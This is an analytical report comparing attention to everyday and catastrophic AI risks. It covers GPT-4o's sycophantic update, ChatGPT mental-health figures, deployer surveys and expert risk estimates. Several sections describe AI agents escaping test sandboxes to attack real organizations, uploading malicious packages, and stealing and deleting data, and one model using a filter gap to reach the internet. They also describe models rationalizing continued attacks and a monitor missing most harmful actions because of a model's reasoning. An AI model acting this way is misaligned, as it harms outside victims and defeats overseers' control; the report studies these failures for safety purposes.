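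Two developers have published figures on the computing power they use for safety. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research compute during one week in July 2026. OpenAI's figure, published that August, covers only automated monitoring. OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks and extended this monitoring to many more research runs after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the Critical threshold. The monitors look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimated that they used about 20% as much compute as the work they monitored, though this varied widely.

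OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 6% measure different things. OpenAI's figure is the compute used for monitoring as a share of the compute used by the work being monitored. If that work took a quarter of a company's compute, monitoring it would take about another 5%. Anthropic's figure covers safety research and leaves out the compute for safety classifiers, which is more like what OpenAI's figure measures. Neither figure separates catastrophic from everyday risks, though the list of things OpenAI's monitors look for suggests they mainly defend against loss of control and cyberattacks.

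OpenAI expanded its monitoring soon after an alarming event, much as companies near a hurricane raised their cash holdings. Unlike those companies, OpenAI had learned something about its own risk. A better test will be whether OpenAI still funds the monitoring after a few quiet years.

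## Were the AI harms that have occurred the ones developers tested for?

AI developers have to choose their tests before they know what will go wrong. The harms that occur later can be used to check those choices. OpenAI has described one of its failures in unusual detail.

### The update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began the release on a Thursday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

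OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning, which means scoring their answers and adjusting the models to give more of the kind that score well. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the score. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI thinks the clicks, together with other changes, weakened the part of the score that had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own.

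Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as math and coding. Its safety tests focused on harm that a malicious user could do directly, but also covered questions about suicide and health. OpenAI also checked whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Experienced staff chatted with the new version, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions of a product.

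No test in the release process specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some staff testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good results from automated tests and approval from users in the A/B test, and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

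The A/B test was a poor check on sycophancy because flattery tends to win approval, so sycophancy could improve the results. The injury rate at BP's Texas City refinery similarly misled managers.

This episode partly supports the usual criticism of developers. OpenAI admitted that its reviews of general behavior were less robust than its reviews of the risks it formally tracked. But nothing in its account suggests that weapons testing took time away from testing for flattery. OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts because users liked the product. It has since added sycophancy tests and committed to treating problems such as flattery and invented facts as grounds for blocking a release.

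### Users in mental distress

OpenAI also acknowledged that it hadn't made people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a primary focus. Six months later, its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of serious distress or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The percentages are tiny, but The Decoder multiplied them by roughly 800 million weekly users and got very large numbers of people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. The last column of the table applies the October 2025 percentages to that newer total, which assumes they hadn't changed.

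| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | At 800 million users | At 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The rows can't be added together because one person may show several signs. The weekly figures also can't be added up over a year, because many of the same people may appear in more than one week. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures rare events can change the results a great deal. If a detector wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 unaffected users, that would be about 800,000 people a week.

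Most importantly, the table counts people who showed signs of distress, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. To estimate the harm, we would need to know how often the chatbot responded badly and what happened afterward. OpenAI reported that an updated version of GPT-5 gave 65% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in real conversations about suicide and self-harm. It did not report what share had fallen short before the update. If 1% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning had been getting a bad response each week, a 65% cut would leave 4,200 people getting one, compared with 42,000 if the share had been 10%.

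OpenAI had tested for some of these harms but not others. It had long included suicide and self-harm in its standard safety tests. It had also studied emotional reliance, but hadn't made it part of the release process. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies, such as psychosis, to the standard tests.

The results suggest the earlier testing mattered. OpenAI gave two versions of GPT-5 deliberately difficult conversations on each subject and used an automated grader to judge whether the responses met the company's standards.

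| Subject of the difficult conversations | Responses meeting the standard, August 2025 version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

The August version did best on the subject OpenAI had been testing for longest, and the model improved most on the subject it had handled worst. The three sets of conversations may not have been equally hard, so the comparison is only suggestive. Clinicians who compared the updated GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39–52% fewer undesirable responses, and agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

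The danger may also not be visible in any single answer. Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that to detect harm to a user's mental health, a developer may have to follow one or more whole conversations, which isn't necessary for most other threats. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it was developing tests that simulate long conversations. In May, it described "safety summaries" as part of its work on risks that become clear only over time. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but the company may try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, so work on an everyday harm could help prevent a catastrophic one.

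By February 2026, a court had combined several private lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into a single proceeding in California, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment, saying that the first filings in such cases often leave out relevant circumstances. A verdict could establish what happened to particular people but not how often such harm occurs.

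### Wrong answers

Chalkidis and Søgaard found that developers have paid much more attention to factual errors than to users' mental health. But a test of general knowledge can miss errors in answers that depend on place and date. Voting rules, for example, differ between states and change between elections, so a model can answer most factual questions well and still give last year's registration deadline. The error is mundane, but someone who learns the right deadline a day late can't vote in that election.

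Tests also make little difference if a bad result has no consequences. OpenAI said that, until the sycophancy episode, it had used its tests for invented facts more to track progress than to decide whether to release a model.

### Break-ins during security tests

Cyberattacks are among the dangers that developers' safety frameworks emphasize most. In 2026, several models attacked real organizations during training or testing by developers or their partners.

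On July 20, OpenAI discovered that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, were attacking the AI company Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that thousands of agents had escaped their *sandbox*, a test environment walled off from the outside world, and that hundreds took part in the attack. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. OpenAI later acknowledged dozens more incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

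OpenAI explained in August that its monitoring at the time had focused on advanced models in use inside the company and on its main training runs, which it considered the most dangerous work. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. In August the company found a fourth case, which dated from January.

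All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside company. Each exercise asked a model to find a secret piece of information on a fictional target and told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, downloaded its users' data and deleted records.

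The vivid event therefore had a mundane cause. The test environments were supposed to be cut off from the internet but weren't, and Anthropic believes none of these incidents would have happened if they had been. Change Healthcare's breach began with a similar oversight, a login portal that nobody had checked.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mostly to the configuration error and described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the real internet was part of a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had also behaved badly. It said they showed "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and "recklessness", a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

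The evidence for this comes partly from reruns in which Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence that the systems were real was unambiguous. A third model had originally stopped its attack after identifying the target as real in its reasoning. When researchers reran that moment, it usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

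### The warnings before the break-ins

Anthropic had described milder forms of both behaviors in its published reports on earlier models. But it had never tested its models on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. When it built such a test afterward, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with about a third for two newer models. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because Anthropic designed the test to provoke bad behavior.

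Anthropic also had a slight warning during training. It made two versions of Mythos 5, one trained with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible, and one trained without them. The version without them did slightly worse on tests of whether it behaved as intended, but the difference was within the usual variation. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behavior.

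The decision resembles OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o, because in both cases clear evidence that people liked the product outweighed a weak sign of trouble. Neither choice was obviously unreasonable at the time. Companies rarely publish reviews of weak warnings that no harm followed, so we can't tell from these two cases how often such a warning should stop a release.

Anthropic had also expanded its security work before the break-ins. That spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company wrote that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outside companies. Developers had correctly identified hacking by AI as a serious danger, but they had paid less attention to the danger of testing for it.

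Some of the remedies are simple. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before every test that the sandbox is sealed and to check that the exercise can be solved. It also wants them to tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no internet access.

### Stopping and delaying training

Both companies also halted or delayed some of their work.

| Company and time | What it stopped or delayed | Reason | Length |
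|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from late July 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release | Hugging Face attack and early signs of dangerous hacking ability in its Astra model | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, after its July disclosures | Security tests of unreleased models and higher-risk training exercises | Its own models' break-ins | Several weeks for the training exercises |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Another agent reached the internet | Open-ended, until OpenAI had confirmed a fix and done more security testing |
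| Anthropic, from November 2026 | The first stage of training for its next model | A higher safety standard, with no incident behind it, according to the company | At least six weeks |

OpenAI announced its first pause on August 18, along with new monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that the monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must stop the work. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

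The monitoring relies partly on models' written reasoning, which Fortune noted doesn't always accurately explain their behavior. Anthropic encountered this problem when testing one of its own monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 break-in. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as fake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

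On September 20, a month after OpenAI announced its improvements, another agent escaped containment. The model, which was in training, was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter on the system that looks up web addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. In its safety case, a structured argument that the work was safe enough to continue, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch also failed.

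Kahn concluded that the August measures had been insufficient. That seems right, because OpenAI had repaired known weaknesses and the next escape used one it hadn't found. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to document their safeguards in a structured way before continuing reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. It described full safety cases as a goal the company was still working toward.

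OpenAI's two pauses are easy to defend because each followed a failure in the company's own systems and gave staff time to work on the cause.

Anthropic's delay is harder to classify. In August, the company said it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay at the end of November, he said no specific incident or concern had prompted it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve security and the model's behavior, and would extend the delay if progress by January wasn't good enough.

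If so, this is the only one of the four decisions that didn't follow a new failure. But it came four months after Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins and two months after Amodei publicly called on the industry to slow down. Amodei's statement rules out a new incident as the cause, but the earlier ones could still have influenced the decision. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but a single day's price is weak evidence of what investors thought about the delay.

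Neither company halted training in a comparable way in response to flattery or mental distress. That difference alone isn't evidence of bias toward vivid risks. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering update in a day because it still had the old version. Pausing training would do little for a user in distress, because that user is talking to a model the company has already released.

### What incident databases can and can't count

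Researchers often use public databases to compare harms across companies. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near misses involving AI, mostly from the news, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that searches news stories automatically. These databases are good evidence that a type of harm has happened at least once. They include reports of fatal crashes of self-driving cars, wrongful arrests based on facial recognition and scams with cloned voices. Developers can use the databases to look for failures that their own tests don't cover.

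AI incident databases are much less useful for showing which harms are most common than for showing that a harm has occurred, because an event usually has to be newsworthy to be included. They will probably include a lawsuit over a death, but not a voter who stayed home after getting the wrong deadline. Someone who gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot may never experience a specific event that a reporter could describe. If critics used the number of entries to decide where safety effort should go, they would bring back the bias toward salient risks that they were trying to correct.

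The number of entries also depends on how hard people look for incidents. The earliest of Anthropic's four break-ins happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. A database built from news reports would have shown no such incidents at Anthropic until July 30 and then three at once, although the models' behavior hadn't changed that day.

Anthropic's later search was a better way to count. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. OpenAI's mental health estimates have a similar advantage because they cover ChatGPT's users in general, not only those who complained. But in both cases, outsiders depend on the company to search its own records and publish what it finds.

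The record of past harms can't measure the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. ChatGPT has been public for four years. If the chance of an AI catastrophe had been 1% in each of those years, the chance of seeing none would have been 96%. At 10% a year, it would still have been 66%. At the usual 95% confidence level, four years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly chances above about 53%. Models have also become much more capable, so the early years are a poor guide to the risk in the next year.

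The break-ins are more informative, because they show that models can get out of test environments and cause damage. But Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that the models had coordinated with one another, pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to hide what they had done. A catastrophe would probably require further steps, and although developers can count escapes, they have no record from which to estimate how often one would lead to a catastrophe. If there were 50 escapes a year, a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe from each would make the yearly risk 0.05%, while a one in 1,000 chance would make it about 5%.

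## What do companies that deploy AI guard against?

Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of its own records for break-ins. A bank that uses a developer's model sees only what happens in its own product, so it can address far fewer risks.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Risks Count?* that deployers rely on a model its developer can change without telling them. Deployers may also get less protection than they expect. They usually reach a model through an API, a connection that lets their software send it requests. Strauss and colleagues warn that many of the guardrails in a developer's own app may be absent when a model is used through an API, which leaves safety up to the deployer. The researchers found little or no published research on how widely or how well deployers add their own guardrails.

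A deployer controls the setting in which its AI is used. It decides which questions a chatbot may answer, which documents it draws on, and whether a person reads the output before anyone relies on it. It also bears the immediate losses from failures, such as refunds, lawsuits and customers who leave. An airline gains little from testing whether its chatbot could help design a virus, but it loses money when the chatbot misquotes a fare. We therefore expect deployers to concentrate on everyday failures.

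### What deployers say they fear and fix

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), has the most detailed recent figures on what deployers say they guard against. Business leaders said which AI risks they considered relevant and which their organizations were actively mitigating. The table shows 11 of the 15 risks.

| Risk | Consider it relevant | Actively mitigate it | Gap (points) |
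|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 3 |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 10 |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 10 |
| Infringing intellectual property | 51% | 40% | 11 |
| Unintended actions by AI systems | 44% | 29% | 15 |
| Reputation | 37% | 29% | 8 |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 13 |
| Fairness | 30% | 22% | 8 |
| National security | 12% | 6% | 6 |
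| Physical safety | 7% | 5% | 2 |

Wrong answers, the standard example of a neglected everyday risk, rank first in both columns. The share of organizations working on them rose from 55% to 71% in a year. These findings fit the measurability theory better than the salience theory.

By contrast, the share of organizations mitigating fairness risks fell from 29% to 22%. Both theories predict that organizations will neglect subtle bias.

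The largest gap is for unintended actions, such as an AI agent deleting files that nobody asked it to touch. Many companies have only recently started using agents, so they may not have had time to add safeguards. Explainability also has a large gap, possibly because companies have no good way to reduce the risk. Nobody can fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer.

The consulting firm McKinsey ran this survey with Stanford. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), about 500 organizations took part between December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or investment. They know the most about their organizations' safeguards, but many were assessing their own work. "Actively mitigating" can also mean anything from a one-page policy to daily testing.

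McKinsey, which also sells advice on this subject, reports that organizations investing at least $25 million in responsible AI were far more likely to profit substantially from AI, and concludes that the investment contributes to those profits. But large, successful companies can afford to spend more on everything, which could also explain the link. McKinsey's text describes the gaps for intellectual property and privacy as especially large, although Stanford's figures show larger gaps for unintended actions and explainability.

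Only 8% of organizations reported an AI incident, which is surprisingly low if wrong answers are as common a worry as the survey suggests. The survey counted only events that led to harm, and organizations can report only the events they notice. Among organizations that reported an incident, the share calling their own response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%. But only about 40 of the 500 organizations reported one, so the drop amounts to about four answers.

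The survey also asked which department was mainly responsible for AI governance. Information security was the most common answer at 21%, and customer care got 1%. So customer care, the department most likely to hear that a chatbot is misstating the refund policy, almost never runs AI governance. That is harmless if customer care passes complaints on to the department that does, but in the earlier example the chatbot complaints were lost in that handoff.

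Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*. The 92 respondents who credited AI with a large effect on profits reported working on more risks than everyone else, especially unintended actions and attacks on technical weaknesses. They were also much more likely to be using AI agents widely, so they had more of these risks to manage.

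### What companies tell investors

American public companies must describe their most significant risks in an annual filing called Form 10-K, and shareholders can sue them if the filing is misleading. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 of these filings and found that the share of companies naming AI as a risk rose from 4% in filings for 2020 to 43% in filings for 2024. Among the large companies in the S&P 500, the share rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, according to The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*.

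The top risk depends on the counting method. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues closely read the AI passages of 50 companies and found an average of 11 sentences on legal risks, 8 on competition, 5 on societal risks such as cyberattacks and bias, and 2 on reputation. None of the 50 mentioned dangerous AI capabilities. The Conference Board instead counted how many S&P 500 companies cited each risk, and reputation came first at 38%, ahead of cybersecurity at 20% (reported in Carrier Management, 2025).

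Most of what British listed companies write about AI risk in their annual reports is vague. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 of these reports. In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% had disclosures that were mostly substantive, meaning that they explained how the harm could happen and gave concrete controls or targets. For example, a statement that the company had set aside £5 million to bring three AI systems into line with European law by a certain date would qualify, but a statement that AI regulation may affect the company's legal obligations would not. Only four of the 9,821 reports described harm that AI had already caused.

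Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the American filings that the companies involved had made before and after. In half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after. Companies that had provided the AI system had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents, compared with 24% for companies that had only deployed it. Deployers may have relied on general warnings about defective products.

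When a company had an incident involving a type of risk it had not disclosed to investors, it disclosed that risk afterward only 9% of the time. But after ChatGPT was released in late 2022, companies started disclosing many types of risk at around the same time. The release seems to have influenced them more than their own incidents did, which is what we would expect if companies respond to salient events. However, ChatGPT also led many companies to use AI more, so some of the new disclosures reflected new exposure to risk.

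None of this measures how much effort a company makes. The law requires companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, and a wrong answer that costs one customer $800 doesn't matter to an airline's shareholders. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but for only 2% of incidents that harmed society more broadly, such as disinformation. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, perhaps because each incident was small relative to its whole business.

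Lawyers also draft these passages defensively, according to National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025), and a detailed account of a company's controls could help somebody sue when the controls fail. Studies found that companies that disclosed cybersecurity risks were more likely to suffer breaches later, but this link weakened after regulators issued guidance in 2011 and companies began disclosing the risks regardless of their exposure. A long list of AI risks may now likewise reflect legal caution more than a company's actual exposure.

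Disclosures about boards have the same weakness. *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (Morrison, 2026) describes a review of more than 3,000 American companies, of which only 245 disclosed any board oversight of AI. Some of the others may have had oversight without disclosing it.

### Four failures and the missing checks

Individual failures reveal more about what deployers actually did, although the cases that become public are unlikely to be typical.

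In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered yes. They had not looked up each decision in a legal database. The lawyer who signed the brief could have insisted on this check, and court rules already made him responsible for what he signed. The case was widely reported, but by the end of 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 court cases involving AI-invented material. Many involved people representing themselves, who have no colleague to check their work.

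In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a discount for bereaved travelers after his trip. Under the policy on the airline's website, he couldn't. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The airline should have compared the chatbot's answers with the written policy, and repeated the check whenever either changed. The manager in charge of fares or the website could have required that.

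In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund the last installment of a fee of about 440,000 Australian dollars for a report to the Australian government. The report reviewed a system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist and misquoted a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a generative AI model. Nobody had opened every reference before publication. The Deloitte partner in charge could have required this check, and the government department could have made it a condition of payment.

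McDonald's screened job applicants with a chatbot called Olivia, run by the company Paradox.ai. In 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into its administration system by entering "123456" as both the username and the password. Another flaw then gave them access to up to 64 million applicants' records. Paradox.ai said that the login belonged to an old test account and that only the researchers had used it to reach the records, which would make this a near miss. The system lacked two baseline security controls, closing unused accounts and requiring a second login step. Their absence had little to do with AI, and McDonald's could have demanded both in its contract and asked for proof.

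The invented court decisions, the wrong fare policy and the false references were all inaccuracies, the risk that organizations most often say they mitigate. An organization can also have a sensible policy and fail to apply it everywhere, as UnitedHealth did with its login portal. In all four cases, someone already had the authority to require the check, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that work on more dramatic AI risks interfered.

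### When checking costs more than the errors

The four cases don't prove that deployers check too little. Each check looks obviously worthwhile now that we know where the mistake was, but a company has to decide in advance which outputs to check, and letting some errors through can be sensible.

Suppose a retailer's chatbot gives 100,000 answers a month and 2% of them are wrong. Each wrong answer costs the retailer $8 on average in refunds and staff time. Having an employee check each answer before it goes out costs $1 per answer and catches 90% of the errors. Checking every answer would cost $100,000 a month and prevent $14,400 in losses, so the retailer should not do it.

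In general, a check is worth making when p × q × L > c, where p is the chance that an answer is wrong, q is the share of errors the check catches, L is the loss from an error and c is the cost of the check. With the retailer's figures, the loss from an error would have to be more than about $56.

Professional documents often pass this test easily. If Deloitte's report had 150 references and each took five minutes to check, checking them all would have taken 12.5 hours. At 400 Australian dollars an hour, that would have cost 5,000 dollars, or about 1% of the fee.

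Even the retailer has cheaper options than having an employee read every answer. Suppose an automated check costs one cent per answer, catches half the errors and wrongly flags 3% of the correct answers. If an employee then reviews every flagged answer and corrects all the errors among them, the process costs about $4,900 a month and prevents $8,000 in losses.

Because a chatbot often repeats the same mistake, the retailer can also test it instead of checking its answers one by one. If a misstated return policy accounts for 300 of the 2,000 monthly errors, it costs $2,400 a month until someone corrects it. Asking the chatbot 500 standard questions each month and checking the answers costs $500. Catching one such mistake every four months would cover that cost, even if each mistake would otherwise have lasted only a month. A test like this might have caught Air Canada's error.

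So far, the calculation includes only the retailer's losses. Suppose 5,000 of the monthly answers are about expensive purchases, and each wrong one costs the customer $200. Having an employee check them would cost $5,000 and save customers $18,000. But if only one customer in ten complains and gets the money back, the retailer saves only $1,800, so it skips the check. This is the external risk neglect that Berger and colleagues describe. Rulings like the one against Air Canada make companies pay for such errors, but only when a customer is willing to bring a claim over a few hundred dollars.

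## Is it a mistake for AI developers to stress catastrophic risk?

An airline whose chatbot misquotes a fare can expect a refund claim and perhaps bad publicity. A developer faces no claims for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and it couldn't pay the damages from a large enough one. This is one of the main reasons for developers to work harder on catastrophic AI risk than their customers would ask them to.

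### Where ordinary pressure runs out

Trout argues that when a product harms customers, the company faces market pressure as well as the threat of lawsuits. Lawsuits are the main protection for outsiders, but they deter a company less when the damage would exceed everything it owns. Economists call a company that couldn't pay for the damage *judgment-proof*, and Trout cites strong evidence of the problem from studies of environmental damage.

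The same reasoning supports work on some everyday risks. A job applicant whom a hiring model scores slightly too low isn't the developer's customer and will probably never learn what happened. Developers therefore can't rely on market pressure to correct biased scores, as they partly can with wrong answers about refunds.

Another reason to stress catastrophic risk is that some catastrophes can't be reversed. When an update made ChatGPT flatter users, OpenAI could undo it within a day. Developers can't fix a fault afterward if it kills everyone or permanently takes control away from people, so they have to act on such a risk before they have a record of failures to learn from. But how much they should spend on it also depends on how likely it is.

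### What AI researchers think the odds are

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The survey asked about extinction in several ways. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for one version of the question, which 1,321 people answered.

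The mean is much higher than the median because some respondents gave very high numbers. A company that trusted every respondent equally should use the mean to calculate expected harm, while the median is a better guide to what a typical researcher thinks.

These researchers worried about other risks besides extinction. More than half thought that each of six scenarios, including misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality, deserved substantial or extreme concern. They also broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have higher priority.

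People who are good at building AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting what it will do, and people who worry about AI may be more eager to answer questions about it. Grace and colleagues took steps to measure and reduce this kind of bias in their survey. The bias can be large. For example, before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a question adapted from that survey.

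*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) puts everyday and catastrophic risks on one scale. In late 2025, a panel of 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over the next five years. They answered in three rounds and could revise their ratings after reading one another's anonymous reasons. They rated each risk twice, once assuming that organizations and governments add no new AI safeguards and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective measures. The table shows the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 for the five risks they rated most severe.

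| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| False information | 13% | 5–10% |

These numbers are less alarming than they look, because an event counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a threshold Hurricane Katrina's damage would have met. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030.

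False information, which many people would call an everyday risk, scored 3.44 out of 5 for average severity, almost the same as the 3.49 for dangerous capabilities. The experts also gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with safeguards. Everyday harms may be able to grow that large, but the estimates may also be too high if people who have to spread 100% across five levels of severity rarely leave the top level almost empty.

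### "Normal technology" and the trouble with probabilities

In September 2026, the head of alignment science at Anthropic wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. Shendruk (2026) objected in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that no data supported such figures.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a broader alternative. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but stayed under people's control. They argue that even if new AI methods are invented quickly, products are slow to build and people are slow to adopt them. They therefore expect the largest effects to take decades, which would give society time to adapt. They present this as the median outcome and do not attach probabilities to it. In *A guide to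 understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they later stressed that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice on catastrophes follows from this view. According to Austin ML Journal Club's summary, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), policymakers should fund research that reduces uncertainty and build *resilience*, the ability to absorb and recover from harm whatever its cause. For misuse, *AI as Normal Technology* favors defenses outside the model, such as better email filters and checks on people who order biological materials, over trying to make a model incapable of helping an attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would themselves cause harm if AI turned out to be normal, partly by concentrating power in a few companies.

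Critics dispute both the essay's forecast and the conclusions drawn from it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to labeling some risks "speculative" and then giving them low priority. That objection seems right under the marginal rule, because not knowing the size of a risk isn't a reason to treat it as small. A later response, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that events have already overtaken, or will soon overtake, some of the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion.

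The break-ins of 2026 are a more direct problem for the essay. Slow adoption gives society time to adapt to products, but the models behind the break-ins attacked real organizations during training and testing, before any customer had adopted them. But the incidents also support the essay's emphasis on ordinary defenses, because a sealed test environment would have stopped the ones Anthropic studied.

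Resilience also needs funding. Supporters of resilience acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. Until that changes, a developer can't assume that others will catch what its own safeguards miss.

### Harms that accumulate, and whose harms they are

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh divides existential risk from AI into two types. A *decisive* risk is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, that weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. On this view, a developer that ignores everyday harm may be neglecting one route to catastrophe.

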